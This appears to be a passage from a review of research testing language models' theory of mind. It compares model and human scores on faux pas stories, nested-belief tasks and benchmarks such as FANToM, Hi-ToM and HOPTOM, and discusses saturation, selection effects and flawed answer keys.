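GPT-4 was still more cautious than people, even when the question was about likelihood. The table shows how often each declined to choose.

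| Ending | People unsure | GPT-4 unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 4% | 7% |
| Neutral | 9% | 47% |
| Speaker seems to know | 0% | 19% |

Being unsure is reasonable for the neutral ending, but less so for the last one. The evidence strongly favors the third explanation. Strachan and colleagues suspect that the caution comes from training meant to stop models from making things up, though they could not test this.

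A gap of about 30 points disappeared within weeks after the researchers reworded the question, without any change of model. If they had not reworded it, and a later model had only been more likely to commit to an answer, its higher score would have looked like better social reasoning.

A second study also found a much smaller gap for GPT-4. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on an adult version of the faux pas test in November 2023 and told it to give the single most likely answer. It scored 92%, against 95% for 59 adults in an earlier study. Their scoring was also more lenient toward hedged answers and covered six questions per story instead of one, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

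The same study shows how much a result can depend on the language of the test. On stories about white lies, threats and irony, GPT-4 scored 89% in German and 64% in English. The adults in the comparison group scored 64%, so GPT-4 matched them in English and scored 25 points higher in German.

GPT-4 also had a weakness outside faux pas. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (2024), Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues gave it an Italian test based on the Strange Stories and a test of naming characters' emotions. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, it scored 100% on the stories test but only 65% on the emotions test, similar to autistic participants.

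### Beliefs nested up to six deep

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested more deeply nested mental states than Strachan's team did. They wrote seven stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about these mental states and ten about facts. The paper came out in January 2026, but the team tested its three Google models in February 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024.

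In the UK, 29,259 people each judged one statement. The table shows the scores for nested mental states, with the second-order figures calculated from the overall scores.

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

GPT-4's lead at the sixth order, which the paper highlights, was not statistically significant. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. Each order has only 14 statements, which the team presented in four slightly different ways, so a couple of badly worded statements could explain the odd ups and downs in the scores. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) shows that some nested questions can also be answered in fewer steps than they seem to need.

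The team counted a statement as correct if most people got it right, so the human scores are those of a crowd rather than a typical person. About 52 people judged each statement in each form. If each had a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have done better than the average participant, even though it only matched the group.

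The weaker models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 53%, and LaMDA, an older Google model, scored 50% because it answered "true" to every question. PaLM scored 59%, and it answered "true" 73% of the time when the question ended in "true or false" but only 47% of the time when it ended in "false or true". Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with added instruction tuning, scored 25 points higher than PaLM. This is better evidence for the effect of tuning than the Leiden comparison, because both models are the same size and got the same prompts.

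### The same tests on newer models

de Haan and colleagues repeated the Leiden battery on the reasoning models they used for their altered stories. The table shows the results. "Strange Stories" is the average over the seven types of story.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
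| Sally-Anne, second order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Strange Stories | 100% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Imposing Memory, third-order beliefs | 75% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Imposing Memory, other orders of belief | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second-order stories include new plots of the kind on which GPT-4 scored lower than seven- and eight-year-olds in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, got full marks on the second-order stories. Claude also got full marks with its reasoning switched off, so this test does not seem to require reasoning.

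The low third-order scores probably reflect one or two difficult questions, because the models missed the same ones and then answered every fourth- and fifth-order question correctly. Some of the marks lost on the Strange Stories are debatable. In one story, a boy cleans the kitchen and then accidentally covers it in flour, and his father walks in and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't seen the mess yet.

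De Haan and colleagues tested no new children, and for some models they marked the written reasoning instead of a separate explanation, so the comparison with the 2023 children is rough. There were only three Sally-Anne stories at each order, so Grok-3-mini's 67% means it made one mistake.

Adults, GPT-4 and GPT-5 have all taken the Strange Stories test. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether readers could tell people's correct answers from those of models. It used eight published stories, and took the answers from GPT-4 and the first human group from Strachan and colleagues.

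| Respondents | Answers with full marks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people (2023) | 295 of 400 | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 119 of 120 | 99% |
| 53 people (newer group) | 267 of 424 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 120 of 120 | 100% |

The newer human figure is uncertain because the 424 answers may include those of nine people whom Zhao and colleagues excluded for having taken the test before. If they do, the total should be 352 and the share 76%, about the same as in the first group.

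GPT-4 was already about 25 points ahead of people in April 2023, and GPT-5 could improve on its score by only one answer. The test had been saturated for over two years when GPT-5 came out, so it can't show whether social reasoning improved between the two models.

The size of the lead is partly due to the scoring. Full marks require a complete explanation, and people paid to answer online have little reason to write one. Among answers with full marks, GPT-4's tended to be longer than people's. GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's, but it still got everything right, so length can't fully explain the lead.

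### Published stories and tests made for people

A battery can reveal uneven abilities that a single test could miss, such as GPT-4's trouble with faux pas. When people take the same items, it can also reveal that some items are hard or ambiguous. But most of these tests are decades old, and models may have seen the stories and answers during training.

Researchers have checked the older models for this contamination and found little sign of it. Jones and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-3's training data contained their published materials. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every published test, and the only significant drop in scores was GPT-3.5's on faux pas. New items are a weaker check for false-belief and faux pas stories, though, because these follow such a regular pattern that a model could have learned it from other stories.

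The Leiden team's version of the Imposing Memory test was unpublished when GPT-4 took it, but the team then put all its materials online. GPT-5 and the other models tested later could have trained on those materials, so their near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than the same scores would have been in 2023.

A test that works for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model may have no perspective of its own to set aside on a false-belief story, which would make the story a different and perhaps easier problem for a model than for a person. Llama 2's faux pas score is an example of this problem with tests. Few people would assume that every speaker is ignorant, so the test's designers had little reason to include stories in which the speaker knew.

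Some philosophers and psychologists think that if these tests are good enough evidence for people, they should be good enough for machines. Others hold that a model without a body or a social life can't have theory of mind, so a high score only proves that the test is flawed. Jones and colleagues prefer to study models the way researchers study chimpanzees, testing them in many different situations and asking whether attributing mental-state reasoning to them predicts their behavior better than simpler explanations do. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, and single out associative learning as an explanation to rule out.

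Giving people and models the same battery of tests seems the most useful approach, but the existing batteries are only partly adequate. Although their tests cover different abilities, nearly all consist of a short written story followed by a question, so a model that is simply very good at reading short stories would do well on most of them.

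## Harder question sets and how long each has lasted

By mid-2023 GPT-4 was doing well on the classic stories, so researchers began writing larger, harder question sets. Seven are now in wide use: BigToM, Hi-ToM, FANToM, MMToM-QA, ToMBench, MuMA-ToM and ExploreToM. Most have hundreds or thousands of questions that a computer can mark, so anyone can rerun them on a new model. Few of the published scores are comparable with each other, however, so the sets are a poorer record of how fast the gaps are closing than they could be.

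### Sets made of stories

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the stories for BigToM. Adding or removing single sentences turned 200 outlines into 5,000 questions. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, and the question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher. GPT-4 got at least 90% of questions of this kind right.

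BigToM's harder questions run backward, from an action to the belief behind it. In one example, Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster, so she presumably still thinks it holds a pearl. On backward questions, 20 people recruited online scored 82% when the character knew about the change and 72% when the character didn't. Gandhi and colleagues attribute these scores to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had noticed.

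Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on stories that GPT-4 had written. They argue that this is not circular, because writing a story with all the facts in view is different from inferring facts that someone has left out. GPT-4 also scored about as well on a set written by Claude 2.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests up to the fourth order of belief, using program-generated stories with five characters, some of whom lie. In one, all five start in a workshop with a pear. Emma puts the pear in a blue suitcase and leaves, and Charlotte and Benjamin follow. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it to a red chest and leaves last. Aiden then tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

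Under the rules given with each story, characters believe a speaker who left the room after they did, and speakers expect everyone to believe them. So Charlotte thinks the pear is in the drawer and Isabella thinks it is in the red chest, but Aiden thinks that Isabella thinks it is in the drawer. Each question has 15 options, so random guessing would score about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. GPT-4 scored 58.1%, or 59.9% when told to reason step by step. Under a stricter rule that He and colleagues also used, an answer counts only if the model gets every lower-order question about the same story right. GPT-4's score under this rule fell from nearly perfect on questions of fact to nearly zero on fourth-order questions.

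*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It has 2,860 new questions, which the team wrote by hand in Chinese and translated into English. Most belong to eight tasks like those psychologists use, such as hinting and faux pas. In one question, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, but Mike feels guilty. The best explanation is that Mike made a serious mistake and worries that others will discover it.

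Twenty graduate students answered the Chinese questions and averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks, compared with 75.3% for the best GPT-4 version. GPT-4 beat the students on false beliefs but did very badly on some other skills. In one item, a robot called Tinklo, on a space station with no plants, sways and bends, and the question is what it might be imitating. "A sunflower" is wrong because Tinklo knows nothing about plants. People got 93.3% of such questions right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7% and 3.3% of the English ones.

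ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues released in December 2024, goes back to stories about who saw what. Its public sample has 13,309 questions on 619 story structures, and about 69% are second-order. A search program looks for stories that current models get wrong, and GPT-4o scored as low as 9%.

### Sets made of conversation and video

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on small talk in which people come and go. In one example, Kailey steps out for coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The model then has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, list everyone who knows the breed, and answer yes or no to whether each person knows it. These questions all depend on noticing that Kailey was away, so a model that gets only some right probably isn't keeping track of who knows what.

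For this reason, the main score gives credit only when every answer about the same fact is right. Under this rule, people scored 87.5% and GPT-4 scored 26.6% with step-by-step prompting. The human score comes from 11 student volunteers who together got 28 of 32 question sets right, so one more failed set would have lowered it by about three points. The rule was also a little easier for people, because they skipped the yes-or-no questions, which would have repeated the lists, while the models had to get those right too.

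The other two sets add video of people in a household. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can infer what one person believes or wants from what that person does. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question of this type in which Karen opens a fridge and then a microwave with chips inside. She leaves the chips, so she was probably looking for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested in that paper, scored 51.5% on such questions about goals and 93.3% on questions about beliefs.

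*MuMA-ToM* (2024) uses scenes with several people and splits the evidence between video and text. The text may contain a conversation that makes sense only with the actions in the video, or describe half of an event while the video shows the other half. In MMToM-QA, the video and the text each covered the whole activity, which made it hard to tell whether a model was combining them.

### The gaps then and now

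The table gives an early score for each set and the best later score from a plainly prompted model. A plainly prompted model gets the question, perhaps with an instruction to reason step by step, but no extra software. Scores in the same row use the same scoring rule, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Set and scoring rule | Released | People | Early score | Gap | Best later score | Gap |
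|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, backward questions, character knows of the change | June 2023 | 82 | GPT-4: 76 | 6 | – | – |
| Hi-ToM, all questions | October 2023 | – | GPT-4: 59.9 | – | o3: 83.8 | – |
| FANToM, every answer about a fact right | October 2023 | 87.5 | GPT-4: 26.6 | 60.9 | – | – |
| FANToM, average of three question types | October 2023 | 91.7 | GPT-4o: 45.3 | 46.4 | Kimi K2: 46.4 | 45.3 |
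| MMToM-QA, all questions | January 2024 | 82.5 | GPT-4o: 61.4 | 21.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 69.4 | 13.1 |
| ToMBench, average of eight tasks | February 2024 | 85.4 | GPT-4: 75.3 | 10.1 | – | – |
| ToMBench, questions pooled | February 2024 | 85.5 | GPT-4o: 79.7 | 5.8 | o3: 81.8 | 3.7 |
| MuMA-ToM, all questions | August 2024 | 93.5 | GPT-4o: 41.8 | 51.7 | Kimi K2: 58.9 | 34.6 |
| ExploreToM | December 2024 | – | GPT-4o: 9 | – | – | – |

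The later scores on FANToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM come from Yi and colleagues, who built a program called PDDL-MIND to track story events but also ran the models without it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model, in July 2025. GPT-4o came out several months after FANToM and MMToM-QA and may not have been the best model on any of the three sets, so these early gaps are approximate.

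FANToM needs two rows because its scoring rules are easy to mix up. Yi and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 45.3% with a human score of 87.5%, which they describe as an average over questions. In Kim and colleagues' results, 87.5% is the human score under the all-or-nothing rule. On the three question types scored separately, people averaged 91.7% (93.8%, 90.6% and 90.6%). The correct gap is therefore about 46 points, not 42.

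ToMBench has a similar problem, but it makes little difference. The later scores come from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with and without reasoning and appears to have pooled all the questions. Weighting the students' scores on the eight tasks by the number of questions in each gives 85.5%, almost the same as their plain average of 85.4%. So o3 does seem to be within about four points of the students. Chen and colleagues also tried counting a story as correct only if every answer about it was right. Under this rule, the students' score fell by 13.6 points and their lead over GPT-4 grew from 10.1 points to 16.2. Their lead over o3 might grow too.

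Hi-ToM has no human score to compare with, and its answer key has errors. Every question appears in two versions with different prompts, and *Beyond Belief Nesting*, the paper that introduced the HOPTOM question set, reports that the two versions have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions. A model that always gave the same answer to both versions could score at most 88.5% across both versions, because it would get at least one answer marked wrong in each conflicting pair. Given that maximum, o3's 83.8% is a very good score. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got 80.3% and 79.8% with step-by-step prompting, so newer models have not clearly improved on o3.

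The sets have lasted very different lengths of time. When BigToM came out, GPT-4 was only six points behind people on one of its hardest question types. Yi and colleagues now call BigToM saturated, citing overall scores of 86.3% for Gemini 2.0 and 82.4% for GPT-4o. They may be right, since people also make mistakes on it, but this is hard to confirm without an overall human score. Fourteen months after ToMBench's release, the gap between models and people on it had nearly closed. Large gaps remained on FANToM and MuMA-ToM in the second half of 2025. None of the scores comes from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so some of these gaps may already have closed.

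### Points per month

Yi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same three sets. The two models came out 16 months apart, so the monthly closing rate is the change in the gap divided by 16. The last column gives the same calculation for GPT-4o and Kimi K2, which came out 14 months apart.

| Set | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points closed per month | The same, ending with Kimi K2 |
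|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 21.1 | 13.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 51.7 | 34.9 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| FANToM, average | 46.4 | 51.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

If the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued, plainly prompted models would match humans on MMToM-QA in late 2027, about 26 months after that model's release, and on MuMA-ToM in mid-2028, about 33 months after it. They would never match humans on FANToM. I would not put much weight on any of these projections.

 

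The results depend a lot on which models are compared. Ending with Kimi K2 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out only two months later, reverses the sign of the change on two of the three sets. The three models come from different companies with different training data and priorities, so differences between the models partly reflect differences between the companies. Successive models from one company would provide better evidence.

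The samples are also small. The published percentages for MMToM-QA are more consistent with a sample of 350 questions, 150 about beliefs and 200 about goals, than with the full 600. At that size, the 8-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true rate of improvement could be between almost zero and nearly one point a month.

Which gap closed faster also depends on the unit. In points, the gap with humans closed twice as fast on MuMA-ToM as on MMToM-QA, but it was much larger to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed 38% of GPT-4o's gap on MMToM-QA and 32% on MuMA-ToM, which makes progress on MMToM-QA look slightly faster.

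Hi-ToM has scores for more than two dates, and they show how uneven progress can be.

| Model | Released | Hi-ToM score | Points gained per month since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 59.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 60.7% | 0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 79.8% | 0.3 |

Scores rose by about half a point a month on average over the whole period, but most of the gain came in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. In May 2024, someone extrapolating from the first two models would have predicted almost no progress.

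Prompts and settings can make as much difference as a new model. The table uses o3's score at its ordinary setting, but Gong and colleagues varied how much the model reasoned, and it scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. Using the score from the lowest setting would raise the rate of improvement between GPT-4o and o3 to 2.1 points a month and turn the gain after o3 into a loss. The three teams that produced these scores also worded their prompts differently.

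A model can change even when its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-4 on FANToM in June and October 2023, with the same step-by-step prompt, and its all-or-nothing score fell from 26.6% to 14.8%. That loss of about three points a month is larger than any of the monthly rates above.

### Why new sets start out hard

Researchers write new question sets because models do well on the old ones, and a set that models already pass is of little use to them. New sets therefore tend to start with a large gap between models and humans, however capable the models are. This selection effect is strongest in ExploreToM, which searches for stories that current models fail, so GPT-4o's score of 9% is partly a result of how the stories were chosen.

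An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people score 90% on a big pool of questions and a model scores 70%, because it always fails a fifth of them and gets each of the others right seven times out of eight. A researcher runs the model once and keeps only the questions it missed. Out of every 100 questions, that leaves 30: the 20 that the model always fails and 10 that it missed by bad luck.

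If the model takes those 30 questions again, it will correctly answer about nine that it first missed by chance and score 29%. If people find the selected questions no harder than the rest, they will still score 90%, so the gap will grow from 20 points to 61. If another company then releases a model that also scores 70% on the full pool but has unrelated weaknesses, that model will score about 70% on the selected questions. The gap will seem to have shrunk by 41 points, although the new model is no better than the old one.

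Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller than this. But the large gap at release can still make models look worse than they are, and the rapid gains that follow can make progress look faster than it is.

The old sets that researchers keep using are also a selected group. Yi and colleagues chose MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and FANToM because substantial gaps remained on them, and left out ToMi and BigToM as close to saturated. This suited their aim of finding out why models fail, but it means the three closing rates above come from sets where the gap had already proved slow to close. The gap on a typical set may close faster.

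A large gap on a new set is therefore weak evidence that progress is slow. Matching people on an old set is also weak evidence of general skill, because a model can learn patterns specific to that set without getting much better at anything else. Kim and colleagues showed this by training Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, on part of FANToM and testing it on conversations about other topics. Its score on two-option belief questions rose from 30.5% to 93.4%, about the same as people's 93.8%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it scored only 53.7% on the same conversations, 34 points below people.

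## What the harder questions demand

A model can get a question about someone's beliefs wrong because it misread the story, because it lost track of who was in the room, or because it understood the facts but drew the wrong conclusion about what the person thinks. A single score doesn't distinguish these causes. Several teams have analyzed the question sets to separate them, and have also found that many questions are easier than their wording suggests and that some official answers are wrong.

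### Giving the bookkeeping to a program

PDDL-MIND, a three-step method that Yi and colleagues released in April 2026, uses a language model for reading and reasoning and an ordinary program for record-keeping. PDDL stands for Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for specifying the possible actions in a small world, what each one requires and what it changes.

1. The model translates the story into PDDL. It lists the people, the objects and where everything starts, and then turns each event into an action such as "open, Karen, fridge, kitchen".
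2. The program runs the actions in order. It skips any that are impossible at that point, and it keeps a record of where things are and what each character has seen and heard.
3. The model gets this record along with the question, and reasons step by step to an answer.

In the story about Karen and the chips, the record shows that she opened the fridge and saw two dish bowls and a bottle of wine, then opened the microwave and saw a salmon, a condiment bottle and the chips.

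The team also tried two weaker versions. In one, the model had to write its own rules for the world instead of using the researchers'. In the other, the model translated the events but did not get a checked record back. The table shows GPT-4o's scores in percent.

| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt only | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| Model writes its own rules | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
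| Translated events, no checked record | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full method | 88.3 | 88.8 | 78.5 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The human score for FANToM is the one Yi and colleagues use, although it comes from the stricter all-or-nothing rule. With the full method, GPT-4o scores higher than people on MMToM-QA and comes within five points of them on MuMA-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty of these tests comes from parsing the story and tracking its events, and much less from reasoning about beliefs.

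Tracking in the narrow sense contributes less than parsing. Translating the events accounted for 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 gained on MuMA-ToM, before the program had checked anything. GPT-4o seems to do much better when given an organized list of events, even if it still has to work out for itself what they imply.

The size of the gain also depends on which starting score is used. *AutoToM* (2025), which introduces another method for inferring mental states, reports that GPT-4o with plain prompting scores 44.0% on MMToM-QA and 63.6% on MuMA-ToM. Measured from those scores, PDDL-MIND's gains would be 44 and 25 points, so its final scores are firmer evidence than its gains.

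### The errors that remained

Yi and colleagues read 40 of the questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full method, 20 from each of the two household sets. In 13 cases, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the record was right, but the model reasoned badly about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise.

Their conclusion is compatible with two-thirds of the errors being about minds, because the count covers only the errors that remained after the program had done its part. GPT-4o originally got 38.6% of MMToM-QA wrong, and the program cut that to 11.7%. Two-thirds of 11.7% is about 8 points, or a fifth of the original errors. The same calculation for MuMA-ToM gives an eighth. With only 40 cases, the true share of reasoning errors among those that remained could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths, which would not change these fractions much.

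A bigger problem is that the errors the method removed may not have been tracking errors. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o's score on questions about beliefs rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%, while its score on questions about goals rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Goal questions offer two options, so the model's original score was below chance, which suggests a consistent mistake. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely candidate, which is a mistake about desire. When a character keeps coming across an object and leaving it, models tend to assume that the character is looking for that object. A clean list of what the character saw and passed over seems to have corrected most of these errors, but that doesn't show that the model had lost track of where anything was.

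It did not fix the whole problem. In Karen's case, GPT-4o had the correct record and even wrote that she might be looking for something else, since she had left the chips. It still chose the chips, because nothing in the story suggested the alternative, a remote control.

One of the researchers' rules in PDDL-MIND is that a person who opens a container sees everything in it, and another is that people hear what is said while they are present. Working out what someone has seen or heard is arguably the first half of theory of mind, and GPT-4 got that half wrong in the stories about transparent bags. If this counts as theory of mind rather than bookkeeping, PDDL-MIND has taken over part of the ability being tested. When the model wrote its own rules, it still kept half of the gain on MMToM-QA and most of it on the other two sets, which is some reassurance. Yi and colleagues warn that the gains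 may partly reflect how well their rules fit these particular sets.

*XToM* (2025), a study of models in several languages, reaches the opposite conclusion. It checks whether models that missed a belief question also missed a factual question about the same story, and finds that all the models often got the fact right and the belief wrong. The paper attributes this to limits in social reasoning. But a factual question in a Sally story requires only the object's latest location, so a model could answer it correctly without tracking who had left the room. The test therefore can't distinguish a failure to track who saw what from a failure to reason about it.

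### One event or four

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (October 2026) points out that a question can mention many minds without requiring much thought about them. Its example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?"

The effective order depends on four beliefs. The first is what Amy thinks, and each of the others adds one name until the last covers the whole question. For each belief, there is a latest event in the story that settles it, and the effective order is the number of different events among these. If *s*ⱼ is the event for the belief with the first *j* names, and *k* is the number of names, then the effective order is *r* = |{*s*₁, ..., *s*ₖ}|, which can never be larger than *k*.

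Suppose all four people watch the cake go into the fridge, and each knows the others are watching. That one event determines all four beliefs, so the answer is the fridge. The effective order is one, although the question is nominally fourth-order.

In an invented story, the four leave one at a time while those who stay watch, and nobody comes back or hears any news.

| Event | Who is present | Belief that it settles |
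|---|---|---|
| The cake is on the table, then Dan leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks: table |
| Carol moves it to the fridge and leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol | Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks: fridge |
| Ben moves it to the oven and leaves | Amy, Ben | Amy thinks Ben thinks: oven |
| Amy moves it to the cupboard | Amy | Amy thinks: cupboard |

Four events determine four beliefs, so the effective order is four. Anyone who loses track partway will wrongly answer fridge, oven or cupboard.

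Small changes to the story bring the required order of reasoning back down. If Carol had left without touching the cake, she and Dan would have left at different times, but the same event would determine what each of them thinks. A character can also say what someone else believes, which establishes several layers of belief at once.

The paper applies this definition to the hardest level of three older question sets. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions and 6.6% of ExploreToM's have an effective order of two. In Hi-ToM, 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) need all four events, and 89 need no more than two. In 85% of the 120, the right answer also matches the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real location. The sixth-order statements that Street and colleagues used to compare GPT-4 with adults have an average effective order of two.

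### Scores when every event counts

The team wrote HOPTOM to test reasoning that a shortcut can't replace. It has 1,000 certified questions, in which every name in the question needs its own event, and 800 control questions that allow a shortcut. Respondents write their own answers. The models first answered without writing out any steps. The table shows the percentage of certified questions answered correctly. The average covers four models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

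| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models | 20 people, no rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 73.5 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 21.9 | 11.7 |

The fall from first to fourth order is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller changes may be. The 200 questions at each order come from only ten plots with the names, settings and wording changed, so one odd plot can move a score by up to ten points. *Beyond Belief Nesting* suggests that the slight rise at fifth order comes from how the stories are built. The deepest belief usually goes back to one of the earliest events, as with the table in the cake story, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right by luck.

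The last column is not evidence that models have overtaken people, because the models had the story in front of them while the participants, recruited through a Chinese online survey panel, could not look back at it. The participants answered only 58.3% of first-order questions correctly, while the online adults in the study by Trott and colleagues scored 82.7% on much simpler passages, so many of the participants' mistakes were probably failures of memory. The sample was also small. Each participant read only three stories, and the 6.7% score comes from 4 correct answers out of 60. HOPTOM does not yet have a usable human baseline from which to measure a gap.

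Under the same conditions, people got 41.7% of the fourth-order control questions right and 6.7% of the certified ones. Shortcuts evidently help people too, so earlier studies probably overestimated how well adults handle deeply nested beliefs. This is a little uncertain, because participants always answered the control questions after the certified ones, when they had already thought about the story once.

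The models' low scores also depend partly on how they were tested. With reasoning switched on, the four averaged 60.5% at fourth order, three times their score without it. And when the team offered seven possible answers to the questions based on prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the certified ones rose from 35.2% to 89.2%. Guessing would score about 14%, and the wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter versions of the question, so elimination alone probably doesn't explain so large a rise. Claude could probably work out most of these answers but failed to produce them when it had to reply at once in its own words. With the same options, however, GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell slightly.

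When models fail, they tend to give the correct answer to a shorter version of the question. This was true of 75% of the wrong fourth-order answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B, two smaller open models. Five-year-olds make much the same mistake on second-order stories. The researchers hid one paragraph at a time from the model to see which one its answer depended on. For these mistakes, the answer usually depended on the paragraph that settled the shorter question, and hiding the one that settled the full question made almost no difference.

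Like Yi and colleagues, the team then moved part of the work to a program. For each event, the model records who saw it and who knew that they had seen it, and the program looks up the answer from these records. This raised the average fourth-order score from 39.3% with step-by-step prompting to 70.3%. When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% using the models' own records. The errors on those questions therefore came from mistakes in recording who knew what about whom.

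### Faults in the answer keys

Some models lose points for correct answers because the test questions are flawed. In the same 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues collected about 13 answers to each of 600 BigToM questions from a pool of 510 people. They kept only the 249 questions with more than 90% agreement. Many of the discarded questions had incoherent stories or debatable answer options. GPT-4o scored 98.0% on the 249 they kept, while *AutoToM* reports a score of 82.4% for it on BigToM as released.

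The difference can't all be due to faulty questions, because the filter also removes sound questions that people find hard. But agreement averaged only about 80% across the six question types. If that means agreement with the official answers, people do about as well as GPT-4o on the original set.

One problem with ToMi is that its computer-generated stories often omit which room a container is in. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 20 people a story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. The official answer is that Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people agreed. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan would have seen the move.

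Some of ToMi's second-order questions also have wrong labels. *Beyond Belief Nesting* used a program that applies fixed rules about who saw what. The program matched the official answer on all 550 second-order questions involving a false belief but on only 68% of the other 1,448. If the program is right, a respondent who reasoned perfectly would score about 77% on the second-order questions. Several later papers, including *Think Twice* (2023), use a corrected version of ToMi, so two published scores may have been graded with different answer keys.

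### Whether GPT-4o's answers fit together

Even a perfect answer key checks each answer separately. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-4o's answers are consistent with one another, as they should be if it has one general idea of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

In their first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. The researchers varied what was in each container, what he believed was in it, and which of two fruits he liked. For each of the 243 combinations, they asked which container he would open. The second setting has the same structure, but the choice is between two films at a foreign film festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the person choosing has beliefs about the genre of each.

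In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions fitted a simple model of human reasoning better than they fitted versions of that model with beliefs, desires or costs removed. GPT-4o would have passed an ordinary benchmark with this result, but the correlation between its predictions about Jason and its predictions about the filmgoer in the matching case was only 0.48. When the researchers gave it an action and asked for the mental state behind it, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

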